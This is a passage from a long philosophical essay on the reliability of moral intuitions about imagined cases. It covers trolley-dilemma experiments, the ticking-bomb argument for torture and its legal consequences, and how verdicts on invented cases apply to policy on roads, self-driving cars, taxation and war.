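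The adjustment for expectations isn't perfect. Readers gave their estimates after judging Joe, so some may have lowered them to justify their verdict. If so, the adjustment removes some of the real effect of force, and the true effect is larger than reported. But people can't report exactly what they expected, so some of the influence of disbelief probably remains in the results.

Another experiment left less room for disbelief. In both of its key stories, a workman stands on a narrow footbridge between Joe and a switch that will turn the trolley. In one, Joe runs for the switch and knocks the workman off on the way. In the other, Joe has to push him out of the way first. The workman dies in both, and readers don't have to believe that his body will stop the trolley. They still rated the push as less acceptable. Disbelief affected the ratings here too, even more clearly than before, but adjusting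 for it didn't remove the difference.

Greene and colleagues also reanalysed ratings of nineteen older dilemmas, using the same scale from forbidden to obligatory. They sorted the dilemmas by whether the agent used personal force and whether he intended the harm as a means or only foresaw it:

| | No personal force | Personal force |
|---|---|---|
| Harm intended as a means | 3.58 | 2.92 |
| Harm foreseen but not intended | 4.25 | 4.53 |

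Across the four combinations of intention and force, intending the harm lowers the average rating by 0.67 without force and by 1.61 with it. The two factors therefore seem to interact. Readers mind an intended harm much more when the agent inflicts it with his own strength.

### When the author insists

Stating the outcome more firmly doesn't seem to solve the problem. Ryazanov and colleagues (2018) ran seven studies with 968 people, reported in *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination*. Even when the researchers told participants explicitly what an act would lead to, participants used their own estimates of how likely that outcome was, and these estimates affected their moral judgements. If readers think one rescue is less likely to work than another, two cases meant to differ only in the agent's intention also differ in their perceived chance of success.

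Disbelief also seems to push people's verdicts towards moral rules. In *When Skeptical, Stick with the Norm* (2019), Körner, Joffe and Deutsch found that people followed moral rules more, and gave less weight to the number of lives at stake, when a dilemma was implausible. This is sensible if they suspect they haven't heard the whole truth. In real life, a stranger who insists that you must kill somebody immediately, that it is certain to work and that nobody will ever know is usually mistaken or lying. But it gives utilitarians some reason to complain about the secret surgeon case, because each stipulation an author adds to protect the case may also make it less believable, and so make readers more likely to condemn the killing.

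None of this is direct evidence about trust or precedent. Greene and colleagues asked whether the results would be worse than described, and a reader who said yes could have meant that the trolley wouldn't stop, that Joe would go to prison or that people would stop walking over bridges. Disbelief about trolleys makes it plausible that readers also disbelieve stipulations of secrecy, but we can't infer from it how much disbelief in secrecy affects their verdict on the surgeon.

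### Five mice and one

Researchers can avoid relying on people's imaginations by giving them a real choice, as Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) did in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*. Some participants faced a cage with five mice and a cage with one. They believed a machine was about to give the five a very painful but harmless shock, and that pressing a button would send the shock to the single mouse instead. In fact, no mouse got a shock. Other participants only read about the choice and said what they would do.

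About 34% of the people who imagined the situation said they wouldn't press the button, but only 16% of those who faced it didn't press it. People's answers to the usual written dilemmas also didn't predict what they did with the mice.

The experiment can't support the conclusion that written dilemmas exaggerate people's resistance to killing one person to save many. A brief shock is much less serious than a death, and people who think a man has a right not to be killed needn't think a mouse has a right not to be shocked. Even in a real setting, a participant may suspect that a university wouldn't torment mice for a psychology experiment, and so may not believe the shock would be real.

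Even a perfect prediction of behaviour wouldn't show whether the behaviour is right. Pölzler and Paulo note that pushing the large man off the bridge could be morally required even if most people refused to do it. The study with mice is a reason not to use people's answers to predict their conduct. It isn't a problem for an author who wants to know whether killing is wrong, unless she assumes that people who sincerely condemn an act wouldn't do it.

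### Answering a different question

Psychologists often treat people who refuse a beneficial trade as having made an error. *Moral rules* (2011), a blog post about this research, gives the example of people who oppose a vaccine even though it is much less likely to cause harm than the disease is. Suppose the disease kills ten out of every 10,000 children, and the vaccine prevents all of those deaths but kills two. Refusing the vaccine then means eight more deaths. People who refuse seem to treat a harm they cause as worse than a larger one they allow.

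Bennis, Medin and Bartels (2010), in *The Costs and Benefits of Calculation and Moral Rules*, questioned this way of counting errors. Counting the refusal as a mistake relies on what they called closed-world assumptions, which treat the options and outcomes in the question as the only ones. They argued that outside the narrow range of situations where people can clearly anticipate the consequences, calculating is far from certain to lead to better results than following moral rules. A commentary, *The Limits of Cost-Benefit Calculation* (2010), went further, arguing that such assumptions virtually never hold and that when they don't, the calculation "often substitutes counting for thinking".

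The opposing commentary, *In Favor of Clear Thinking* (2010), accepted many of their specific points but called their conclusions misguided and potentially dangerous. It recommends calculating better. Someone who worries about precedent or fairness can include them in the calculation, as we did when we estimated the deaths that might follow from the surgeon's operation. But omissions do the most damage when they all bias the result in the same direction. In the surgeon's case, the five patients are easy to count, while the fear that keeps someone from a check-up is hard to trace, so a quick calculation will tend to favour the killing.

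This dispute suggests another explanation for the reader who says that people would stop going to hospital. She may be reasoning well about a world in which newspapers and relatives could find out what happened. If so, she has misunderstood the author's question. Her answer may be a good one to the question she thought she was being asked, but we still don't know how she would answer the author's.

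### What survives

Greene and colleagues found that disbelief affected the ratings, but that the pole and trapdoor cases still received different ratings after they had allowed for it. If readers had condemned pushing only because they doubted it would work, that difference should have disappeared. The effect of disbelief is therefore not enough to show that intuitions about imagined cases are worthless.

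But the part that remained may not help critics of utilitarianism, because even after every correction for disbelief, people's judgements can still be influenced by something they would rather ignore. Cushman and Greene (2011) report that people often defend their verdicts by saying that it is wrong to cause harm, or to intend it, and generally judge in line with these principles. Physical force also affects their judgements, but they tend to regard it as morally irrelevant. Few would say that a murderer deserves much credit for using a trapdoor instead of pushing the victim.

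In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*, Greene argues that deontology, moral theory that emphasises rules, rights and duties, comes from different psychological processes than consequentialism, and that consequentialism is more likely to involve genuine reasoning. If so, he thinks, the psychology may cast doubt on deontology, though he calls the argument speculative. In a later summary, Greene (2016) makes more modest use of the trolley research, treating it as scientific knowledge about ourselves to consider when we try to bring our principles and judgements into agreement.

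The doubt about ordinary intuitions also applies to those that favour utilitarianism. People learned that five deaths are worse than one in a world where saving more people seldom required killing anybody. If a strange case makes "don't kill him" unreliable, it could make "save the five" unreliable too. People also have no experience with numbers like 3^^^3, so they may have a poor sense of how bad dust specks in that many eyes would be. The other influences Pölzler and Paulo list, such as the order and wording of the cases, can sway a reader towards either answer. Studies have also found that men and women answer trolley cases somewhat differently, as do American, Russian and Chinese participants, but these differences alone don't show which group is right.

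Hare had a reply, because he didn't want to base utilitarianism on moral intuitions. In an answer to the philosopher J. L. Mackie, printed in Frey's collection, he argued from the meaning of "ought". Anyone who says that I ought to do something must say the same of everybody in an exactly similar situation, whichever position he would occupy in it. Hare thought that if the speaker fully imagines being each of the people affected, he will give their preferences the same weight as his own, and that this leads to utilitarianism. Hare appealed only to intuitions about language, such as our sense that "all the books are blue, but one isn't" is a contradiction.

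If this argument works, utilitarians can distrust all our reactions to the surgeon without weakening their own case. Mackie doubted that it does. He accepted that everyone should get a fair chance, but denied that fairness means adding up different people's preferences as a sensible person adds up his own. Many utilitarians also make a simpler argument, that it seems obviously better for one person to die than five. They can't then dismiss the judgement that the surgeon must leave the young man alone, which seems just as obvious.

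Someone who regards the intuition as useful but false faces a further difficulty. *How Neuroscience Can Vindicate Moral Intuition* argues that ordinary moral judgements can serve the purpose Greene has for them only if people accept them as correct when deciding how to act, and not merely as useful. Patients are safer, as we saw, with a surgeon who believes in their right not to be killed, which is a reason to leave his belief alone but doesn't make it true.

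We could copy the method used for the footbridge to test how much readers' verdicts on the surgeon depend on side effects they add to the story. One group would judge a secret killing and another a public one, and both would estimate the chance of discovery and the number of people who would die from avoiding doctors. Suppose a reader of the secret version puts the chance of discovery at 30% and expects twenty deaths if it happens. His estimates imply six expected deaths, where the story's author intended none. Since the operation saves a net four lives, he could condemn it without giving the young man's rights any weight. Another reader might put both estimates at zero and still condemn the surgeon. Her estimates wouldn't explain her verdict, although Hare could still say that her upbringing had led her to it before she made them.

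## The ticking bomb: from one permitted act to a legal rule

In the ticking bomb case, the police have caught a terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city and won't say where it is, and they can find it in time only by torturing him. According to the Prindle Institute (2022), an ethics centre, several British politicians, including Theresa May and Boris Johnson, invoked cases like this before a parliamentary committee to defend the possibility of authorising torture. They used a judgment about one imaginary captive to argue about what a government may do, whereas hardly anyone wants to change the law because of the surgeon's case.

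International law rules that possibility out. As the political theorist Jamie Mayerfeld explains, the ban on torture goes back to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, and many treaties and constitutions now repeat it.

The story has become stricter over the years. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *Torture and Method in Moral Philosophy*, quotes an early version by Michael Walzer from 1973. A political leader authorises the torture of a captured rebel who "knows or probably knows" the location of bombs in apartment buildings, which will go off within twenty-four hours. Later authors made the bomb nuclear and dropped the "probably". A full version now stipulates that:

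- the captive planted the bomb or knows where it is;
- the bomb is real and will kill a great many people unless somebody disarms it;
- there is enough time to torture him and reach the bomb, but not to evacuate the city;
- he will stay silent without torture and tell the truth under it;
- nothing else will find the bomb;
- this is the only time, so nobody tortures anyone else as a result.

### What one case can refute

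In *A Defense of Torture*, Allhoff (2005) treats these conditions as sufficient for torture to be permissible, but not necessary. If they all hold, torture is permissible, and if one fails, the case doesn't settle whether it is. Critics often object that the conditions never all hold at once, for example because the police are never certain. Allhoff thinks they misunderstand the argument, since the verdict only covers cases where every condition holds. For the same reason, accepting the verdict doesn't yet mean approving of any actual torture.

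Allhoff treats side effects in the same way. He says an author can simply stipulate that the torture won't harm the interrogator, provoke more terrorism, or distress people who know it goes on. He compares the case with Transplant, which can give people a reason to reject consequentialism whether or not any healthy patient has ever been at risk of being killed for their organs. He also challenges critics to say which imaginary cases are too remote from reality to matter for a moral theory, because he sees no non-arbitrary way to draw that line.

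Some opponents object to discussing torture through invented cases at all. The security forces of apartheid South Africa tortured Albie Sachs, who later became a judge of the country's Constitutional Court. They poured water on him and prised his eyes open, when there was no ticking bomb. He told a conference on torture that he couldn't attend the other speakers' sessions, because it would be "horrific" to discuss the subject by making up situations. McMahan replies that Sachs's account moves us because he was an innocent man in the hands of a cruel regime, and not because it really happened. If the victim had been an apartheid jailer, beaten by captors who wanted the keys to cells where guards were torturing prisoners, one might still condemn the beating, but one would have to argue for that judgment.

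A single possible case of justified torture is enough to refute the claim that torture is wrong whatever the stakes. McMahan (2008), in *Torture in Principle and in Practice*, opposes legal torture but thinks its opponents should concede that such a case is possible. Most people who call torture absolutely wrong accept killing in some cases, such as self-defence, even though a short period of torture can be less bad for the victim than death. They also have to say how much pain counts as torture, since twisting somebody's arm presumably doesn't. Wherever they put the threshold, they must explain why inflicting pain just above it can never be justified when inflicting pain just below it sometimes can.

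An absolutist can still answer that the police must let the bomb go off. The case doesn't prove her wrong, but it shows what her view requires, and few people are willing to accept that. The philosopher Michael Davis takes a less vulnerable position, that torture is absolutely wrong for all practical purposes because no real situation has ever justified it or ever will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Torture* objects that he needs to say how much would have to be at stake to justify it. Someone who thinks ten lives would be enough has to rule out many more real emergencies than someone who thinks it would take a million.

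McMahan thinks torturing the captive can be permissible because the captive is liable, meaning that he is to blame for the fact that somebody must suffer and so has lost his right not to suffer this harm. McMahan uses another case to test the view that torture is right whenever it prevents a much greater evil. In this case the captive hasn't planted a bomb but has ordered his men to torture one innocent person in a secret location. We can find the place only by torturing the captive, and we would have to hurt him more than his men will hurt their victim. McMahan thinks this could still be permissible, and if so, the number of lives saved isn't what justifies it.

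The reason torture is permitted in one case matters when we turn that permission into a rule. Suppose the terrorist would give in sooner if the police tortured his small child in front of him. If only the size of the evil counts, the police might have to torture the child. A rule based on preventing the greater evil therefore puts innocent people at risk whenever officials believe that enough lives depend on torturing them. Basing the rule on liability instead would protect the child, but it would require officials to know who is guilty.

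Allhoff says that accepting the verdict has no important practical consequences and wouldn't by itself justify the treatment of prisoners at Guantánamo. Yet he writes in his abstract that the argument "paves the way for the justification of torture in the real world" because it eliminates moral theories that would have forbidden it, which is what his critics fear.

### Whether torture can happen only once

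The philosopher Henry Shue conceded in 1978 that he couldn't deny torture was permissible in a case exactly like this one, though he warned that "artificial cases make bad ethics". *Torture in Dreamland* (Shue 2006) took a harder line. It argues that the story improves on reality by adding advantages that are rare in practice, such as having the right man and getting a prompt, truthful answer, and by leaving out what comes with real torture, above all the organisation that carries it out.

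The legal philosopher David Luban described some of what the ticking-bomb story leaves out. Somebody has to train interrogators to overcome their revulsion at causing pain. Doctors have to keep captives alive until they talk. Lawyers have to say what the interrogators may do, and in 2002 lawyers in the US Justice Department advised that physical pain counted as torture only if it was as intense as the pain of something like organ failure. Bob Brecher, in his book *Torture and the Ticking Bomb*, emphasized speed. An amateur is unlikely to get the truth out of a determined terrorist within the hour, so the interrogator in the story has to be a professional.

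Two of the stipulations, that the torture works and that it happens only once, are hard to combine. Torture that works quickly and reliably needs people who have practised, and if they have practised, this isn't the only time. An author can make the interrogator a lucky amateur. The case is then still a counterexample to absolutism, but a government can't rely on such luck when it makes policy.

Police officers need no special training to hurt someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reprints an account by John Blackler, a former officer in New South Wales. On a very hot day, a man stole a car from a petrol station while a three-year-old was asleep on the back seat. The police soon caught him with property from the car in his pockets. They told him the child could be dead or brain-damaged in another twenty minutes, but he kept denying everything. They beat him until he told them where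 he had left the car. The child was alive but dehydrated and too weak to cry.

The encyclopedia treats this as torture with a substantial moral justification, and it is hard to wish that the officers had only kept asking. But according to Blackler, the officers left the beating out of their statements and claimed that the thief had volunteered the location. The thief's own lawyer then used this lie to ask for a lighter sentence. So an act that needed no institution still led several officers to deceive a court. This is also a story about a success, and police officers have less reason to tell philosophers about beating someone who didn't know anything.

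Where torture becomes routine, ordinary police work suffers. According to the encyclopedia, junior investigators in India often have little or no training in interviewing and rely on beatings instead. Research on taped interviews suggests that British police were also poor at questioning suspects in the period when officers used violence against the Birmingham Six, who were wrongly convicted of bombing two pubs. This affects the stipulation that nothing else will find the bomb, because a force that has forgotten how to question people will soon run out of other methods and so face apparent emergencies more often than a competent one.

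### Torture warrants

The American law professor Alan Dershowitz drew a different lesson from the fact that officials torture people in secret. In *Why Terrorism Works* (2002), he argued that officials who believe in a ticking bomb will use torture whether or not it is legal, so the law should at least require them to do it openly. They would have to get a warrant from a judge beforehand, which would create a record of the decision and make somebody responsible for it. Dershowitz expected less torture overall, because judges would turn down weak applications.

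One difficulty is that if there is time for a proper hearing, there may also be time to find the bomb another way. A judge could grant a warrant by telephone in a few minutes, but she would have little chance to test what the officials told her. She would probably hear only their side, and much of their evidence would be secret. Such a warrant would record the officials' belief that the stipulations hold, but it would not make that belief any more likely to be true.

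Dershowitz's premise also weakens his case for torture warrants. If the law can't restrain officials who feel sure about a bomb, it isn't obvious why they would obey a judge who refused them a warrant, so secret torture might continue alongside the authorised kind. Warrants would reduce the total amount of torture only if judges prevented more of it than legal permission encouraged, and nobody has figures for either.

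Somebody would also have to carry out the warrants. The philosopher Uwe Steinhoff denies that legal torture must grow into an institution, since the law lets people kill in self-defence and this hasn't created an institution of self-defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this is true of private citizens but not of the police. Once the law allowed officers to shoot people to protect the public, police forces created the job of sniper, with its own training and procedures. Because warrants are for officials, police snipers are a better comparison than private citizens defending themselves.

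Israel allowed limited forms of torture until 1999 and has banned them since. The Public Committee Against Torture in Israel still collected testimony of violence, painful tying and humiliation from the period between September 2001 and April 2003. The encyclopedia cites this as a sign that torture is hard to remove once the law has allowed it. That may be right, but suicide bombings were also frequent in those years and could have led to torture even in a country that had never permitted it.

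Most of the encyclopedia's other examples come from places where torture was illegal all along, including American police stations around 1930 and a prison in New South Wales where officers systematically beat inmates. These examples support Dershowitz's point that bans often fail. But according to the encyclopedia, Australia has since largely eliminated torture in its prisons and police forces, though with great difficulty. A ban's failure can therefore also be a reason to enforce it better.

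Warrants would also change public argument. Scheppele (2005), in *Hypothetical Torture in the "War on Terrorism"*, observes that once people admit torture is right when enough is at stake, they stop debating whether to torture and start debating how much is enough. During a war on terrorism, the answer tends to favour torture, because an attack could be enormous if nobody prevents it.

### When officials only believe the stipulations

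If a law permitted torture only when the suspect really knew where the bomb was, officials could follow it only by acting on what they believed. In practice, the rule would authorise torture whenever they believed that the stipulations held. The following invented figures illustrate what such a rule could do.

Let f be the share of people tortured under the rule who know nothing useful. Let s be the chance that torturing someone who does know leads the police to a bomb they wouldn't have found otherwise. The number of people tortured by mistake for each bomb found is then f ÷ ((1 − f) × s).

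| Share of captives who know nothing | Tortured by mistake per bomb found, if torture always works | The same, if it works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 |
| 90% | 9 | 18 |
| 99% | 99 | 198 |

Even careful officials may not be near the top of the table, because the rule requires them to be right about all six stipulations at once. If they are 90% sure of each, and the stipulations are independent, the chance that all six hold is 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

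They also have to pick a few guilty people out of many suspects. Suppose they investigate 10,000 people in a year, ten of whom know about a bomb. They correctly identify nine of the ten and wrongly suspect only 1% of the other 9,990, or about 100 people. They torture all 109, of whom 100 know nothing, so f is about 92%. If torture works half the time, they find between four and five bombs and torture about 22 people by mistake for each one.

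Someone who only adds up the suffering may still accept the rule. If each bomb would have killed a thousand people, torturing 22 innocent people by mistake for each bomb is terrible, but less terrible than the explosion. So the calculation alone doesn't defeat the rule, but it does show that anyone who defends the rule is defending the torture of innocent people, which the original story was designed to exclude.

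The calculation also assumes that officials will torture only when the evidence is as strong and the threat as immediate as in the original case. *Needles Under the Nails (2005)*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, describes how they might relax both conditions. The police have several suspects and don't know which of them planted the bomb, so they torture them all. The more people they pick up, the surer they can be that at least one of them knows something. In other cases, the suspects may still be building a bomb, or may only want to build one. Soon officials are rounding up people who might know someone who might have information.

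The reasoning seems sensible at each step because the chance of having the right person does rise. If each suspect has a 2% chance of knowing about the bomb, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 100 suspects knows about it, but on average 98 of the 100 don't.

Real officials have acted on much less. Bellamy's *No pain, no gain?* describes the case of Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer whom American officials detained while he was changing planes in New York in September 2002, because somebody had photographed him drinking coffee with a suspected terrorist. After thirteen days they put him in leg-irons and flew him to Syria, where his jailers beat him regularly for a year and kept him in a dark, damp cell. Torture that went on for so long cannot have been an urgent search for a bomb. A Canadian inquiry later found no evidence that he had committed any offence.

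McMahan thinks it matters what kind of mistake officials make. Arar was innocent, and torturing an innocent man wrongs him however reasonable the suspicion was. But suppose several people have filmed a man throwing a grenade into a school bus, and the police later catch him entering a crowded restaurant with explosives under his coat. The police torture him to find out where his group will strike next, because they reasonably believe another attack is imminent, but there is no plot. McMahan still calls this torture objectively wrong, since no good could have come of it. Yet he thinks the man may have no complaint, because the man's own crimes made the police believe he was still a threat.

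If that is right, the 22 mistakes in the example may not be equally bad. A rule could try to use this by allowing torture only when a suspect's guilt was beyond reasonable doubt. It would miss many people who knew about bombs, and officials would still decide when that standard was met.

### Permissible but always illegal

McMahan accepts that torture can be morally permissible but argues that the law should forbid it without exception. Others had held both views before him, beginning with Tibor Machan in 1990, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

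His main reason is that officials considering torture decide for themselves whether it is justified. Those with unjust aims usually believe their aims are just, and even those with just aims are tempted to see a justification where there is none. Governments protect their own torturers, and nobody can do much to punish a powerful government. McMahan thinks only a negligible proportion of the torture in human history has been justified. Anything that makes torture easier will therefore mostly increase unjustified torture.

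He also rejects the idea that the United States could safely allow itself an exception it denied to others. A country that used torture while urging other governments to give it up would not be persuasive.

McMahan admits that a complete ban will sometimes lead to innocent deaths. He compares it to gun control. If a country gets rid of most handguns, a person who meets an armed criminal may die because they don't have one, but far fewer people will be attacked. It would be irrational to choose a better means of defence if that meant needing it much more often.

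The two views are consistent. As we saw with Rawls, the reasons for having a rule can differ from the reasons that apply to a single act. The encyclopedia's example is a speed limit. A skilled driver in a good car on an empty road may be safer above the limit than most people are below it, and the police may still fine him. A more serious example is the shipwrecked sailors who killed and ate their cabin boy to stay alive. The court convicted them of murder and the authorities then commuted their sentence, but nobody proposed legalizing such killings.

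Whether the combination is stable in practice depends partly on what happens to an official who breaks the law. After news of the abuse of prisoners in Iraq, Quiggin, blogging as John Q (2004), asked in *The ticking bomb problem* what somebody should do after torturing a prisoner in the belief that it was justified. He thought nobody had asked this before. The officers in New South Wales hid what they had done. Shue suggested in 1978 that a torturer should have to show at a public trial that the act had met every condition for being permissible.

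If courts always let such people off, the law contains the exception that McMahan wanted to keep out of it. The defence of necessity excuses someone who breaks a law to avoid a greater evil, but the encyclopedia warns that "greater evil" is so vague that judges might favour the security services over the people they hurt. If courts instead always impose the full penalty, they will occasionally imprison someone for doing what was morally permissible, which is much harder to accept than an undeserved speeding fine.

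A German case falls between the two. In 2002 Wolfgang Daschner, a senior police officer in Frankfurt, ordered that a boy's kidnapper be threatened with torture. The kidnapper revealed where the boy was, but the boy was already dead. A court convicted Daschner but gave him only a warning and a suspended fine. The sentence may have been fair to Daschner, who was trying to save a child and had the right man. But other officers can read about it, and a ban with lenient sentences works only if officials can't count on leniency when they decide what to do.

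A real risk of prison might also discourage officials from torturing on a hunch without stopping them in an emergency. An official who expects to spend ten years in prison will probably go ahead if he is sure that a city is about to be destroyed, but not if he merely thinks a suspect looks evasive. McMahan sees no danger that scruples will stop people from using torture in a true ticking bomb case, because they are so often tempted to use it when much less is at stake. But a fanatic who is wrong about the bomb may be just as willing to go to prison as a conscientious official who is right.

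It is less clear whether the public can hold both views at once. People might resist torture more firmly if they believed that it was always wrong. If so, it might be morally right to teach them that, even if it is false, much as Sidgwick wanted to keep his doctrine about secret acts quiet. McMahan doubts that deception is necessary, because he thinks ordinary people find practical arguments against torture more convincing than appeals to human dignity. Scheppele's account of how the debate shifts suggests the opposite, as does politicians' use of the ticking bomb before Parliament. Neither side has measured which arguments work better. One could test this by giving some people McMahan's argument and others an absolutist one, then asking both groups about a case like Arar's.

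McMahan also considers an official who refuses to torture a captive and later learns that he knew about an attack that killed thousands. McMahan would tell her that she did the right thing given what she could know, since torture would achieve nothing in most situations that look the same to her. He adds that if she had known all the facts, torture might have been permissible despite weakening the taboo against it.

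That last remark makes a side effect relevant again to judging a single act. If a firm ban protects many people, anyone who openly breaks it does some harm to them as well as to the captive. The more good the ban does, the more must be at stake before an official may break it.

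## Applying verdicts on imagined cases to public and charitable decisions

Few people will ever have to decide whether to torture a captive, but most of us vote, pay taxes and sometimes give to charity. Philosophers have used imagined cases to argue about all three. Anyone who argues this way needs some reason to think that the verdict has external validity, meaning that it also holds for the real decision.

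Dowding (2022), in *How to use imaginary cases in normative theory*, uses an election experiment to illustrate what can go wrong. Researchers show people a made-up candidate's election address and photograph, changing only the colour of the candidate's hair. Even if hair colour has a small but real effect on how people say they would vote, it might have no effect in an actual election, where voters know far more about the candidates and may hardly notice their hair.

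### Verdicts that stay inside the story

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt told people about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister at college who sleep together once on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, decide not to do it again and keep it secret, and afterwards they feel closer. Nearly everyone condemned them. When Haidt asked why, people mentioned danger to a child or psychological harm, but the story excludes both.

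Dowding suggests that a philosopher who takes the story at face value might find nothing wrong with what Julie and Mark did. But he thinks the story has zero external validity, because outside it contraception sometimes fails, people can't be sure how they will feel later, and they reveal secrets they sincerely promised to keep. So the verdict doesn't apply even to a real brother and sister who resemble Julie and Mark as closely as possible. He thinks one could say the same of every case that stipulates certainty.

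Physicists also assume things that are never true, such as a lever without friction, but they can work out how much difference the friction makes. If lifting a load would take a push of 100 newtons without friction, and friction adds 5, they push with 105. We tried something similar when we estimated how many deaths would follow from lost trust in the surgeon. Nobody knows how to make such a correction for a promise or a right that an imagined case leaves out.

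External validity is central to the criticism of thought experiments by James Wilson, a philosopher who writes about public health. He thinks it is a mistake to assume that understanding simple cases will let us understand complicated ones. His model is medical research, where laboratory and clinical findings have to inform each other. A drug that kills cancer cells in a dish may do nothing for a patient, and a patient's unexpected reaction can prompt new laboratory research. Similarly, a philosopher may need to learn how a hospital obtains consent before she can tell which imagined cases about consent are worth discussing. Wilson also points out that much of the work in a real decision is finding out what the options are, whereas in a trolley case they are already given.

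Dowding accepts that imagined cases often have problems of validity, but he doesn't think this counts against using them. He thinks a critic should say what the author used the case for and why it fails in that use. For example, he cites experiments in which one in five people disapproved of a bystander turning the trolley. This is a serious problem for an argument for a universal principle that depends on everyone approving. It matters much less to an author who is comparing cases, because fewer than a third approved of saving the five in the comparison cases, and that difference still needs explaining.

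The psychologists Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014) ask whether people take these dilemmas seriously, whether the events resemble anything in their daily lives, and whether they think about them as they would about a real emergency. They suspect that the most popular dilemmas do badly on all three counts. If they are right, that is another reason, besides the study with mice, not to use the answers to predict how people behave.

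Verdicts on some imagined cases carry over well to real decisions because the real situation has the same structure. In an example by the philosopher David Estlund, a patient needs an operation from two doctors, Slice and Patch. She dies if Slice cuts and Patch doesn't sew, and she suffers for nothing if Patch sews and Slice hasn't cut. If a successful operation has a value of 10, doing nothing 0, and either half alone −1, neither doctor ought to start unless the other will do his part.

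Suppose one charity could build a rural clinic and another could train nurses for it. A clinic without nurses wastes money, and so does training nurses who have nowhere to work. The outcomes rank in the same order as before, so neither charity does wrong by refusing to act alone. We still can't tell from the structure who is to blame if nothing happens. Dowding notes that in Estlund's story it might be the hospital's administrators, whose job is to get the doctors into the same room, but perhaps nobody has the job of coordinating the two charities.

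### Fried on certain deaths and small risks

In a 2012 article, the legal scholar Barbara Fried objected to the dominance of trolley cases. In a typical case, she argued, the person choosing is an individual, not an institution, and knows for certain what each choice will lead to. The victims are particular people, usually close by. The choice comes up only once, so readers don't consider what would happen if the same principle governed thousands of decisions.

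Most of the harm that people do to one another comes from useful activities such as driving, building houses, making medicines and running factories. Each time somebody does one of these, there is a small risk to people they will never meet. Fried argues that philosophers who reject utilitarianism have concentrated on rarer kinds of harm and have no workable alternative to weighing total costs against total benefits in the common cases.

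Speed limits show the difficulty of applying verdicts on imagined cases to public decisions. Suppose that lowering the limit on a country's motorways would prevent 40 deaths a year and add five hours to the annual driving time of each of 20 million drivers. That is one death prevented for every half a million drivers delayed. In the equivalent trolley case, a driver could save half a million passengers five hours each by running over a man trapped on the railway line, and everyone would say that the passengers must wait.

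If that verdict applied to motorways, the government would have to lower the speed limit. But people also die at the lower limit, so the same argument would require further reductions until cars were too slow to be of much use.

Considering one driver at a time gives the opposite answer. If the 40 deaths fall randomly among the 20 million drivers, the higher limit raises each driver's risk of dying that year by 1 in 500,000. Many people would accept that to save five hours. But if a government approved a hundred such policies because each risk seemed negligible, 4,000 people a year would die. Neither a ban on killing nor a general permission to impose small risks helps the transport ministry much, because it has to decide how much safety is worth how much time. This is a more realistic version of the dispute about dust specks.

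But Fried's objection doesn't show that trolley cases are irrelevant to decisions about roads. Suppose engineers propose crash barriers down the middle of a road. The barriers would stop cars from hitting oncoming traffic, but their posts would be dangerous to motorcyclists who slide into them.

| Road users | Number | Deaths a year without barriers | Deaths a year with barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
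| People in cars | 9.8 million | 49 | 3 |
| Motorcyclists | 200,000 | 1 | 3 |

The barriers save a net 44 lives a year, but they also triple a motorcyclist's risk, from 1 in 200,000 to about 1 in 67,000, which the net figure doesn't show. Someone who has thought about trolley cases will notice that the barriers protect one group partly by endangering another, and may ask the engineers whether they could cover the posts. The trolley case helps her notice this risk, but its verdict doesn't settle what to build.

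She also needs to look beyond this one project. Motorcyclists who lose from the barriers may gain from better road surfaces elsewhere, and she can't tell from a story about a single choice whether such losses even out. Drivers may go faster because of the barriers, and if that led to another 44 deaths a year, the whole gain would disappear.

Self-driving cars have made trolley cases look practical, because engineers have to decide in advance how such a car should behave. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, defends the cases even on the assumption that no car will ever face one. Similarly, the ideal gas law describes many real gases well, even though it assumes particles that take up no space. Critics object that trolley cases involve certainties, while cars have to deal with risks. Keeling replies that a car which weighs outcomes by their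 probability still needs some measure of how good or bad each outcome is, and imagined cases help to work that out. In one of his examples, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd, and the car could save the crowd by driving into him. If only the amount of harm mattered, the car would have to do so, but Keeling thinks it is permissible for the car just to brake. He agrees that programmers shouldn't use trolley cases as instructions, partly because a car in a collision won't know how many people are involved. *Of Trolleys and Self-Driving Cars* holds that the trolley problem has lessons for how to reason about these cars but doesn't directly show what they should do.

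### What a story leaves out about society

Inventing cases with risks and large populations could answer Fried, but it wouldn't satisfy Christopher Kutz, a law professor at Berkeley. His *Deadly Drones, Killer Trollies* (2022), on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, attacks the method itself. Kutz regards morality as the fabric of social life, and he thinks cases about strangers on a track leave out the shared history, laws and relationships that moral judgements depend on.

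One of Kutz's targets is Robert Nozick's argument against redistributive taxation. In Nozick's example, basketball fans willingly pay to watch Wilt Chamberlain play, and he becomes rich. Nozick asks what could be unjust about this, and argues that a state could prevent it only by continually interfering with people's choices. Kutz objects that the story leaves out the economy that provides the fans' incomes, the political and social harms of unequal wealth, and the fact that modern taxes are automatic and unobtrusive.

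These omissions matter for some uses of the story and not for others. The story refutes the claim that great inequality can arise only through robbery or cheating, because nobody in it has robbed or cheated anyone. But a finance minister who cites it against a tax on large fortunes has to consider what their owners can do with them, such as buying newspapers or paying for election campaigns, and how that affects people who never bought a ticket.

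Kutz's more serious charge concerns war. The traditional rules let soldiers attack enemy soldiers but not civilians, whichever side is in the right. Over the past two decades, some philosophers have tried to replace these rules with judgements about which individuals are liable to be attacked. They begin with cases of one person defending himself against another, then consider people who help an attacker indirectly, such as an ambulance driver who saves a would-be murderer or a farmer whose crops feed an army. According to Kutz, this has led them to endorse killing Red Cross workers and taxpayers who contribute to an unjust war. He thinks such philosophy has helped to justify drone warfare, and mentions an American strike that killed ten Afghans, relief workers and their families, whom the military had wrongly linked to a terrorist threat. Seven of the dead were children.

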